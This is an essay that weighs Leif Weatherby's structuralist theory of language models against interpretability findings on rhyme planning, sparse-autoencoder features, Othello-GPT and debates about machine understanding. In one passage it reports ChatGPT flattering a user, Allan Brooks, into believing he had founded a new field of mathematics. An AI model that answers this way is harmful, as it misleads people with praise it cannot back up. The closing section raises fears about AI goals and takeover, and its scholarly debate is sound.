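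Jakobson's authority has declined. Cámara Outes (2024), in *The Three Jakobsons*, reports that literary scholars now seldom cite him, and attributes this to the rigid positions of his American years, when he wrote this essay. *A critique of Jakobson's deduction of the "poetic function"* (2026) argues that he never validly derived the poetic function from the other five functions of language.

The most direct evidence for Weatherby's identification comes from Chinese poetry. Kurzynski's *Updating Roman Jakobson's 'Poetic Function' with Vector Semantics* describes a model that he and his colleagues trained to recognize parallel couplets in classical verse. In a couplet by Wang Wei, a bright moon shines between pines and a clear spring flows over stones, so *moon* corresponds to *spring* and *bright* to *clear*. The key vectors of corresponding characters point in similar directions, so the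 equivalence between their positions in the poem appears in the attention mechanism.

But the researchers trained this model to detect parallelism, so it is not very surprising that the model learned to represent it. They also found no such alignment in couplets that weren't parallel. Attention can therefore represent poetic equivalence where a text has it, but this result gives no reason to think it does so in ordinary prose.

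### The rabbit couplet

Rhyme is a good test of how equivalence shapes a sequence in an ordinary chatbot. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from October 2024, to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the researchers expected the model to write word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end of the line.

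To look inside, they built a second model that imitates the first but replaces its MLP neurons with 30 million "features", many of which correspond to recognizable concepts. Features for *rabbit* and *habit* were already active at the line break, before the second line began. The researchers then changed the original model's internal state at that point:

- When they suppressed *rabbit*, the model wrote a line ending in *habit*.
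- When they also suppressed *habit* and added *green*, it wrote towards *green*, which doesn't rhyme.
- In a random sample of 25 poems, adding *rabbit* or *green* made the line end in the added word 70% of the time.

In the carrot couplet, the change had an effect only when made at the line break. The planned word also influenced the middle of the line, where the *rabbit* features promoted *like*, since a comparison is one way to get from hunger to a rabbit.

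The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their method also copies the original model's attention patterns without explaining them, so it can't show why a head attends to one token rather than another.

The couplet fits Jakobson's formula well. The sound of "grab it" brings up a set of equivalent words, and the model builds a sequence that leads to one of them. The couplet can also be described as planning, because a representation of a later word forms early and affects the words in between. The two descriptions are compatible, since Jakobson described a pattern in the finished text and the researchers described how a model produces it.

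However, planning is the more general description, because the model could also write towards *green*, where there was no rhyme to build on. *Rabbit* also isn't yet part of the message when it affects the choice of *like*, so it is misleading to say the message relates only to itself.

Other models seem to rhyme differently. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested 14 openly available models by replacing each model's internal state at one position with its state from a prompt that had a different rhyme. Only Google's Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme when they replaced the state at the line break. In that model, five attention heads passed the rhyme from the last word of the first line to the line break. Altering what those heads passed on produced the new rhyme 57% of the time, compared with 63% for replacing the whole state at the line break.

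The other models relied on the rhyme word itself throughout the second line, even though many of them also had information about the rhyme at the line break. This fits Weatherby's description better than the *rabbit* couplet does, because the second line draws directly on a word already in the message. However, these figures come from only five pairs of prompts.

A model that relies on the rhyme word may also plan ahead. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, had 23 models write couplets, then removed the first line and the final word of the second, and asked each model to complete the second line again. The models supplied a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, so the rest of the line must already have favored that rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, are more cautious. They found that the Qwen-3 models represent a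 coming rhyme but don't adjust the preceding words to fit it.

Maar and colleagues also traced the rhyme through Gemma2 9B, a smaller Google model. Two attention heads accounted for 59% to 93% of the effect in the four couplets they analysed, and later MLP layers turned the heads' output into particular words. The same heads contributed little when the model answered questions. These results support a much narrower claim than Weatherby's, that a few attention heads help realize the poetic function when a model writes verse.

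### Poetry and poems

Weatherby distinguishes poetry, a potential that language already has, from a poem, which a person deliberately makes out of that potential. In a passage that Farrell quotes in *Cultural theory was right about the death of the author*, Weatherby says that a poem "unites poetry with an intention". He therefore doesn't conclude that LLMs are poets, even though they can write poetry, because only a person can write a poem.

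Jakobson gives him some support, since the girl who said "horrible Harry" used a poetic device without meaning to. But Jakobson separated poems from other verse by whether the poetic function dominates, not by intention. He thought it doesn't dominate in "Thirty days hath September", because the rhyme's purpose is to help people remember the calendar. By that test, a model's couplet could qualify as a poem.

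The *rabbit* experiment also makes Weatherby's line harder to draw. The model represents a word in advance and writes towards it, which is at least a little like having an intention. It may fall well short of one, because the experiment doesn't show that the model had any reason to want a poem. Weatherby would need to say what else an intention involves, and whether the person who asks for the couplet can supply it.

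### Ideology as a ready-made package

In Wolfendale's summary, Weatherby places poetry at one end of a range and ideology at the other. Poetry combines words in unusual ways, while ideology uses the familiar combinations that come most easily. Weatherby calls these familiar combinations semantic packages, one of which joins *vaxx* to *experts*, *sheeple*, *masking* and *research*. He locates ideology on the surface of language, where one can study it directly, rather than in a hidden structure beneath it.

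Weatherby had already written about this in a 2023 Jacobin article, *ChatGPT Is an Ideology Machine*. The article opens with a message that an office at Vanderbilt University sent out about a shooting at Michigan State University. The message was boilerplate about community and inclusivity, and a footnote credited ChatGPT with the first draft. The office apologized a day later. Without the footnote, people might well have taken the message for an ordinary official statement.

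The book's most detailed example concerns Theodor Adorno, who wrote *Dialectic of Enlightenment* with Max Horkheimer. Weatherby found that a model summarized that work well but made mistakes about his colleague Matthew Handelman's book on mathematics and critical theory. The model kept attributing to Handelman the view that mathematics is "socially constructed", which he doesn't hold.

Weatherby's explanation is that the model can draw on a great deal of writing about *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, but far less about critical theory and mathematics together. Those who have written about both include scholars who often call mathematics socially constructed, and members of the far right who blame Adorno's circle for relativism. He thinks the model's mistake reveals this package of associations, and that LLMs can therefore be "forensic with respect to ideology".

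Weatherby presents part of this explanation as a guess ("I would venture a guess"). The scholars could account for the phrase without the far right. Anthropic suggests another part of the explanation. Claude normally declines to answer when it lacks information, but recognizing a name can switch off this default even when the model has no other information about the person. That could explain why a model answers a question about Handelman at all, but not why it gives social construction as the answer. To test his account, researchers could remove the far-right texts from the data of a model whose training data is public, retrain it and see whether the mistake persists.

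## Whether language models understand language

Weatherby holds that language models produce real, meaningful language, and that this doesn't make them intelligent. He told Manley that nobody has captured intelligence and that he isn't sure the idea is coherent. He also rejects understanding as a test of whether a model's output counts as language. Farrell's *Cultural theory was right about the death of the author* quotes him as writing that computers don't "understand" computation either, "But they do it, as Turing proved."

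A machine computes if it goes through the right steps, whether or not it understands them. Weatherby's critics dispute that language works the same way, so the comparison with computation illustrates his view without supporting it.

Weatherby also recommends studying language as a system of signs and leaving questions about the mind aside. As the host of Robots for the Rest of Us' *Reckoning with the Mindless Speech of AI* summarizes him, he further claims that models have no minds or intentions and therefore prove that language requires neither. One can follow the recommendation whatever models turn out to be like inside. But if they write well because they have developed some understanding, they are no longer an example of language without it. Weatherby's argument therefore depends more on whether models understand language than he admits.

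### Remainder humanism

Weatherby thinks most people in that debate are "remainder humanists", who define the human by whatever machines supposedly cannot do. He described the habit to Manley as saying that "machines can do x, but we can do it better or more truly." He says this approach could go no further once ChatGPT came out, and that Emily Bender then retreated to the position that the essence of language is the speaker's intent, while Chomsky claimed that language is really cognition, not words.

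Bender, Koller and Chomsky may be wrong, but they did not retreat to their views to avoid crediting chatbots with understanding. Bender and Koller tied meaning to communicative intent in 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT, and Weatherby himself says that Chomsky has held his view since 1957.

He also applies the label to people who fear superintelligence. Although they expect machines to surpass us at everything, Weatherby argues that they accept the same contest between humans and machines, and ask what to do with "our tiny patch of remaining earth" once we lose. He thinks both camps are so concerned with the line between human and machine that they never look at language itself. That may be a fair complaint about where people direct their attention, but diagnosing why they hold their views doesn't answer Bender's argument.

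### The mind behind the text

Bender's encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) discusses ELIZA, a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966. ELIZA followed simple rules, such as swapping pronouns, so that it answered "You hate me" with "What makes you think I hate you?" Weizenbaum assumed that anyone who saw the rules would realize the program understood nothing. Instead, his secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

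Bender explains this through research on how people understand one another. Readers consider what the writer knows and believes, and ask what he or she must have wanted to convey by choosing those words, rather than extracting a meaning contained in the words themselves. They have to "imagine a mind behind the text", and they do so by reflex even when there isn't one. Bender concludes that LLMs, though far more complex than ELIZA, also only manipulate linguistic form.

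This weakens Weatherby's main evidence. He infers that engineers have captured language because nobody can reliably tell a model's writing from a person's, but readers who automatically assume a mind behind the text are poor judges of whether anything is missing. Weatherby also objects to Bender's phrase "synthetic text", because he thinks all text is synthetic. But her complaint is that nobody meant anything by the text, and calling human writing synthetic too doesn't answer it.

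Weatherby's book offers a better answer. As Kirschenbaum (2025) reads it in *Matthew Kirschenbaum reviews Language Machines*, communicative intent is only a secondary property of the sounds and symbols people produce. Kirschenbaum swears near the start of his review, then asks whether readers were just trying to grasp his intent. They probably weren't, since tone and genre affect readers too. Still, the joke depends partly on knowing that a scholar chose to swear in an academic journal.

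Bender's argument also has a gap. The reflex explains why people would see a mind in a chatbot even if it had none, but it can't show that the chatbot has none. Weizenbaum knew what ELIZA was doing because he had written its rules. Nobody wrote an LLM's rules that way, so researchers have to find out what it has learned.

In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, the linguists Futrell and Mahowald (2026) object to the inference that a model trained on strings can represent only strings. People learn to speak from sounds, and nobody concludes that they can represent only sounds. In one of their examples, turning "The boy who can swim is tired" into the question "Is the boy who can swim tired?" requires finding the main verb. A program that moved the first auxiliary to the front would produce "Can the boy who swim is tired?" In 2018, researchers found that an older kind of network learned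 a shortcut based on word order. In 2025, others used the same data with a more realistic training objective, and their models learned the rule based on sentence structure.

Futrell and Mahowald find it hard to believe that today's leading models "do not understand language at all". Bender could reply that sentence structure is still form. Answering her would require a test of whether a model grasps what words mean.

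### The parrot that says "red"

Wolfendale offers such a test in *Computation and its Connotations*, and it doesn't depend on intent. He borrows the philosopher Robert Brandom's example of a parrot that says "That's red!" whenever its trainer shows it something red. The parrot may be perfectly reliable, but it doesn't understand *red*, because it doesn't know that red things are coloured and aren't green. It is roughly the reverse of Bender and Koller's octopus, since it has contact with red things but doesn't grasp what follows from calling something red.

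On this view, which Wolfendale takes from Brandom and Wilfrid Sellars, a word's meaning is mainly what it contributes to inferences. Anyone who understands *east* and *west* can infer "New York is east of Los Angeles" from "Los Angeles is west of New York". Perception and action matter too, as when somebody hears that it's raining and picks up an umbrella. But a blind biologist can understand *tiger* without being able to recognize one by sight, though the biologist does have to know that tigers are animals.

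An account of meaning based on inference is closer to Weatherby's view than Bender's is, because inferences are relations among sentences. But Wolfendale objects that Weatherby doesn't separate inference from looser kinds of association. In most contexts, *strange* and the older sense of *queer* support the same inferences, but *queer* also brings up associations that can change the direction of a conversation. Wolfendale calls the inferential relations implication and the others connotation. LLMs learn both together and can't give priority to implication, which he thinks is why they have generally been better at style than at logical consistency. He therefore considers what they learn "pre or proto-cognitive", whereas Weatherby treats language as separate from cognition.

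Wolfendale speculates that training for reasoning may separate the two. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Engineers train them by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely, and can often score an answer by checking whether it is correct. Training should make steps that only sound right rarer, because they will lead to wrong answers more often than steps that follow logically.

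### Understanding as seeing connections

Researchers can also look for understanding inside the models. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, start from Wittgenstein's remark that one kind of understanding consists in "seeing connections". They distinguish three tiers:

- Conceptual understanding connects different appearances of the same thing, such as the name of the Golden Gate Bridge, a description of it and a photograph.
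- State-of-the-world understanding connects concepts into facts, such as that Marie Curie was a physicist, and keeps track of changes.
- Principled understanding replaces a collection of memorized facts with a procedure that connects them. Some networks memorize their training examples for a long time and then, quite suddenly, start to get new cases right, often while becoming simpler inside.

Their evidence for tracking changes comes from Othello-GPT, a small transformer that researchers trained on the moves of the board game Othello. The model received sequences such as E3, D3, C5, but no rules and no view of the board. The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the position of the pieces from the model's internal activity, and found that the model kept track of the board.

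One of the researchers compared this to a crow that overhears games through a window and starts calling out legal moves. A grid of seeds on its perch matches the board. When someone rearranges the seeds, the crow calls a move that is legal only in the new position, so it must have been using the grid.

This result fits structuralism in one respect. Saussure compared language to chess, where a piece's value depends on its position among the others, and Othello-GPT recovered a system of positions from sequences of moves alone. But according to Wolfendale, Weatherby treats a model's language as a surface without depth. That view is harder to defend when the model keeps track of a board that never appears in its text.

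Beckmann and Queloz also raise a more general problem for Weatherby. If understanding consists in grasping connections, a system that has learned the relations among signs may already have some understanding. In that case, LLMs become less convincing as examples of language without understanding if structuralism describes them well.

Weatherby could reply, though he hasn't done so in these terms, that a system can contain connections without seeing them. A dictionary is full of connections but understands nothing. It therefore matters whether a model uses its internal representations, as the crow used its seeds. Even if it does, Beckmann and Queloz consider the result radically different from human understanding. They would rather study how these "strange minds" work than give a yes-or-no answer about whether models understand.

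### Features or artifacts?

Weatherby does reply to research of this kind in *Reify This* (The Ideas Letter, 2026), written with Tyler Shoemaker, who teaches English, and Benjamin Recht, an engineer and computer scientist. To reify something is to treat an abstraction as if it were a thing. The essay's main example is *g*, the general intelligence that early psychologists derived from correlations among test scores. They used factor analysis, which summarizes many measurements by a few underlying variables. They then treated *g* as the cause of the scores from which they had calculated it, even though the method would also find a factor in data on oak trees, boat speeds and cat whiskers.

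The essay accuses AI researchers of doing the same with sparse autoencoders. These address a practical problem, which is that a model seems to represent far more features than it has neurons, so one neuron takes part in many of them. Researchers record a layer's activity as a list of numbers, x, and train a second network to approximate it as a sum:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a direction in the space of possible activity, and each f gives the strength of one feature. The second network has many more features than the layer has neurons, but a penalty during training keeps almost all of them at or near zero for any one text. To find out what a feature represents, researchers look at the texts that activate it most. There can be millions of features, so researchers often use a language model to label them.

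Weatherby and his co-authors focus on those labels. In experiments by researchers outside Anthropic, the sentence "Homer takes us on an epic journey" received the label "numeric values and related words". The label for the word *In* described a space followed by a capital T or D. The word *way* was labelled "the word 'way'", which seems correct but uninteresting.

The bad labels show that one shouldn't trust a language model to name features, but a real feature can have a wrong label, so they don't show that the features are artifacts. The essay calls Anthropic's most famous feature cherry-picked, but three labels from other people's experiments aren't a representative sample either.

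That famous feature belongs to Claude 3 Sonnet and is most active when the input concerns the Golden Gate Bridge. When Anthropic's researchers turned it up and asked the model what it was, the output was "I am the Golden Gate Bridge". When someone asked for the highest-calorie food at McDonald's, the answer was again the bridge. The comparison with *g* fails here because the psychologists couldn't turn up *g* in a person and watch what happened. If the bridge feature were only an artifact of the second network, it would be a strange coincidence that turning it up made the first network produce text about the bridge.

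However, one successful feature is little evidence about millions of others. Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge studies in which autoencoders captured statistical artifacts or found features that failed on new data. This criticism doesn't apply to the Othello result, which doesn't depend on autoencoders. Probes have a different weakness, which is that researchers decide in advance what to look for.

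By Wolfendale's standard, the experiment gives little support for calling the bridge feature a concept. Anyone who understands *bridge* knows that bridges don't answer questions and aren't on the menu at McDonald's. Turning up the feature made the model bring the bridge into everything, which looks more like uncontrolled connotation than a grasp of what follows from being a bridge.

The feature also responds to the bridge's name in Chinese and Tagalog. This is awkward for Saussure's view that a concept's value depends on the other signs in its language, though the name of a landmark is an easy case. A more informative test would be whether a model represents French *mouton* with one feature or with separate features for the animal and the meat.

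The charge of reification also applies to Weatherby's own work. He attributed a model's mistake about Handelman's book to a "semantic package" that he inferred from the model's output, without changing anything inside the model. The Ideas Letter essay itself warns that one can always find a prompt that makes an LLM produce what one hoped for.

### Reasoning with words

The best current test of whether language can be separated from cognition comes from mathematics. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that in May 2026 a "general-purpose reasoning model" from OpenAI solved a famous open research problem in a single attempt.

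The ELIZA effect can't explain the solution's success, which doesn't depend on a reader imagining a mind behind it. A step that only resembled good mathematics would have made the solution fail. In Wolfendale's terms, a solution has to hold by implication, whatever part connotation played in finding it. It is less clear how the model found the solution, and Quanta Magazine describes the science of AI reasoning as far from settled.

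A structuralist could answer that mathematics is the ideal case for a theory of relations. Whether a formal proof is valid depends on how its symbols relate to one another, not on what they refer to, and Saussure called language "a type of algebra". Perhaps a computer can find a proof without understanding it, just as it can check one.

Weatherby hasn't made this reply, and its last step is the weak one. A proof checker follows fixed rules, but no such rules exist for finding a proof. Wolfendale gives the example of Fermat's last theorem. Its statement uses only whole numbers, addition and exponents, but Andrew Wiles's proof needed elliptic curves and modular forms. Discovering that something so remote is relevant is a good example of seeing a connection. If a model does this, it seems arbitrary to say that it has language but no cognition.

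Weatherby's latest public statements are about reasoning. The abstract of his October 2026 lecture at Princeton's Center for Digital Humanities, *How to Reason with Words*, argues that if LLMs can reason, "the source of that reason must be words", and that poetics and rhetoric, rather than deduction and induction, play the leading role in it. He also led a workshop there that month, *Can LLMs Reason?*, on what modern models do beyond "next token prediction".

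Weatherby may be right about where a model's ideas come from, and Wolfendale also thinks that connotation can inspire discoveries. But whether an idea has produced a proof depends on deduction. Current systems also don't get all their abilities from words. Reinforcement learning adds information about which steps lead to correct answers, and tools such as code interpreters return results that weren't in any text.

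The abstract also warns that metaphor slides into metaphysics "unchecked by the model", a description that fits better when nothing else checks it either. The Ideas Letter essay discusses Allan Brooks, a father in Toronto who came to believe, over three weeks of talking to ChatGPT, that he had invented a new field of mathematics. When he said that pi "seems like a 2D approach to a 4D world", ChatGPT told him he was tapping into one of the deepest tensions between mathematics and physical reality. The mathematician Terence Tao said the reply blurred technical terms with informal uses of the same words. Connotation was passing for implication, and Bender's account explains why Brooks could easily have taken the reply as a sign of understanding.

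### Can a language have goals?

Weatherby dismissed superintelligence in his interview with Manley as "an event that is not occurring". Farrell finds a more general argument in the book, that languages can have biases but not goals, and that the same must be true of mathematical models of language. He writes that English is "never going to become conscious and decide to turn us into paperclips". The phrase alludes to a thought experiment about an AI that pursues a trivial goal at humanity's expense.

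The conclusion doesn't follow, and the wording is Farrell's, not Weatherby's. English has no goals partly because nobody trains it to achieve anything, whereas companies do train chatbots to achieve things, after the models have learned to predict text. The Ideas Letter essay describes the document that Anthropic uses to train Claude, which ranks safety above ethics and both above general helpfulness. Weatherby and his co-authors accept that this training deeply shapes the model's behaviour.

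Training a model towards an end doesn't prove that the model has a goal, though. It might only have learned to use wording that scored well.

But habit is a poor explanation when a model adjusts what it does to reach a particular result. The rhyming couplets are a very small example. When researchers added the word *green* to the model's internal state, it wrote a different line that led up to that word. It seems natural to call the word the aim of the line, and doing so doesn't require the model to be conscious.

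A structuralist might object that "aim" is one more name that treats a statistical tendency as a thing. Weatherby hasn't made this objection, though it would fit his essay. But a name that helps us predict what a model will write serves much of the purpose of the word *goal*.

Writing towards a word falls far short of planning to take over the world, and it doesn't show that the people Weatherby mocks are right. But the comparison with English isn't enough to dismiss their fears. Dismissing them would require an argument about which goals training produces and how capable systems with those goals will become.
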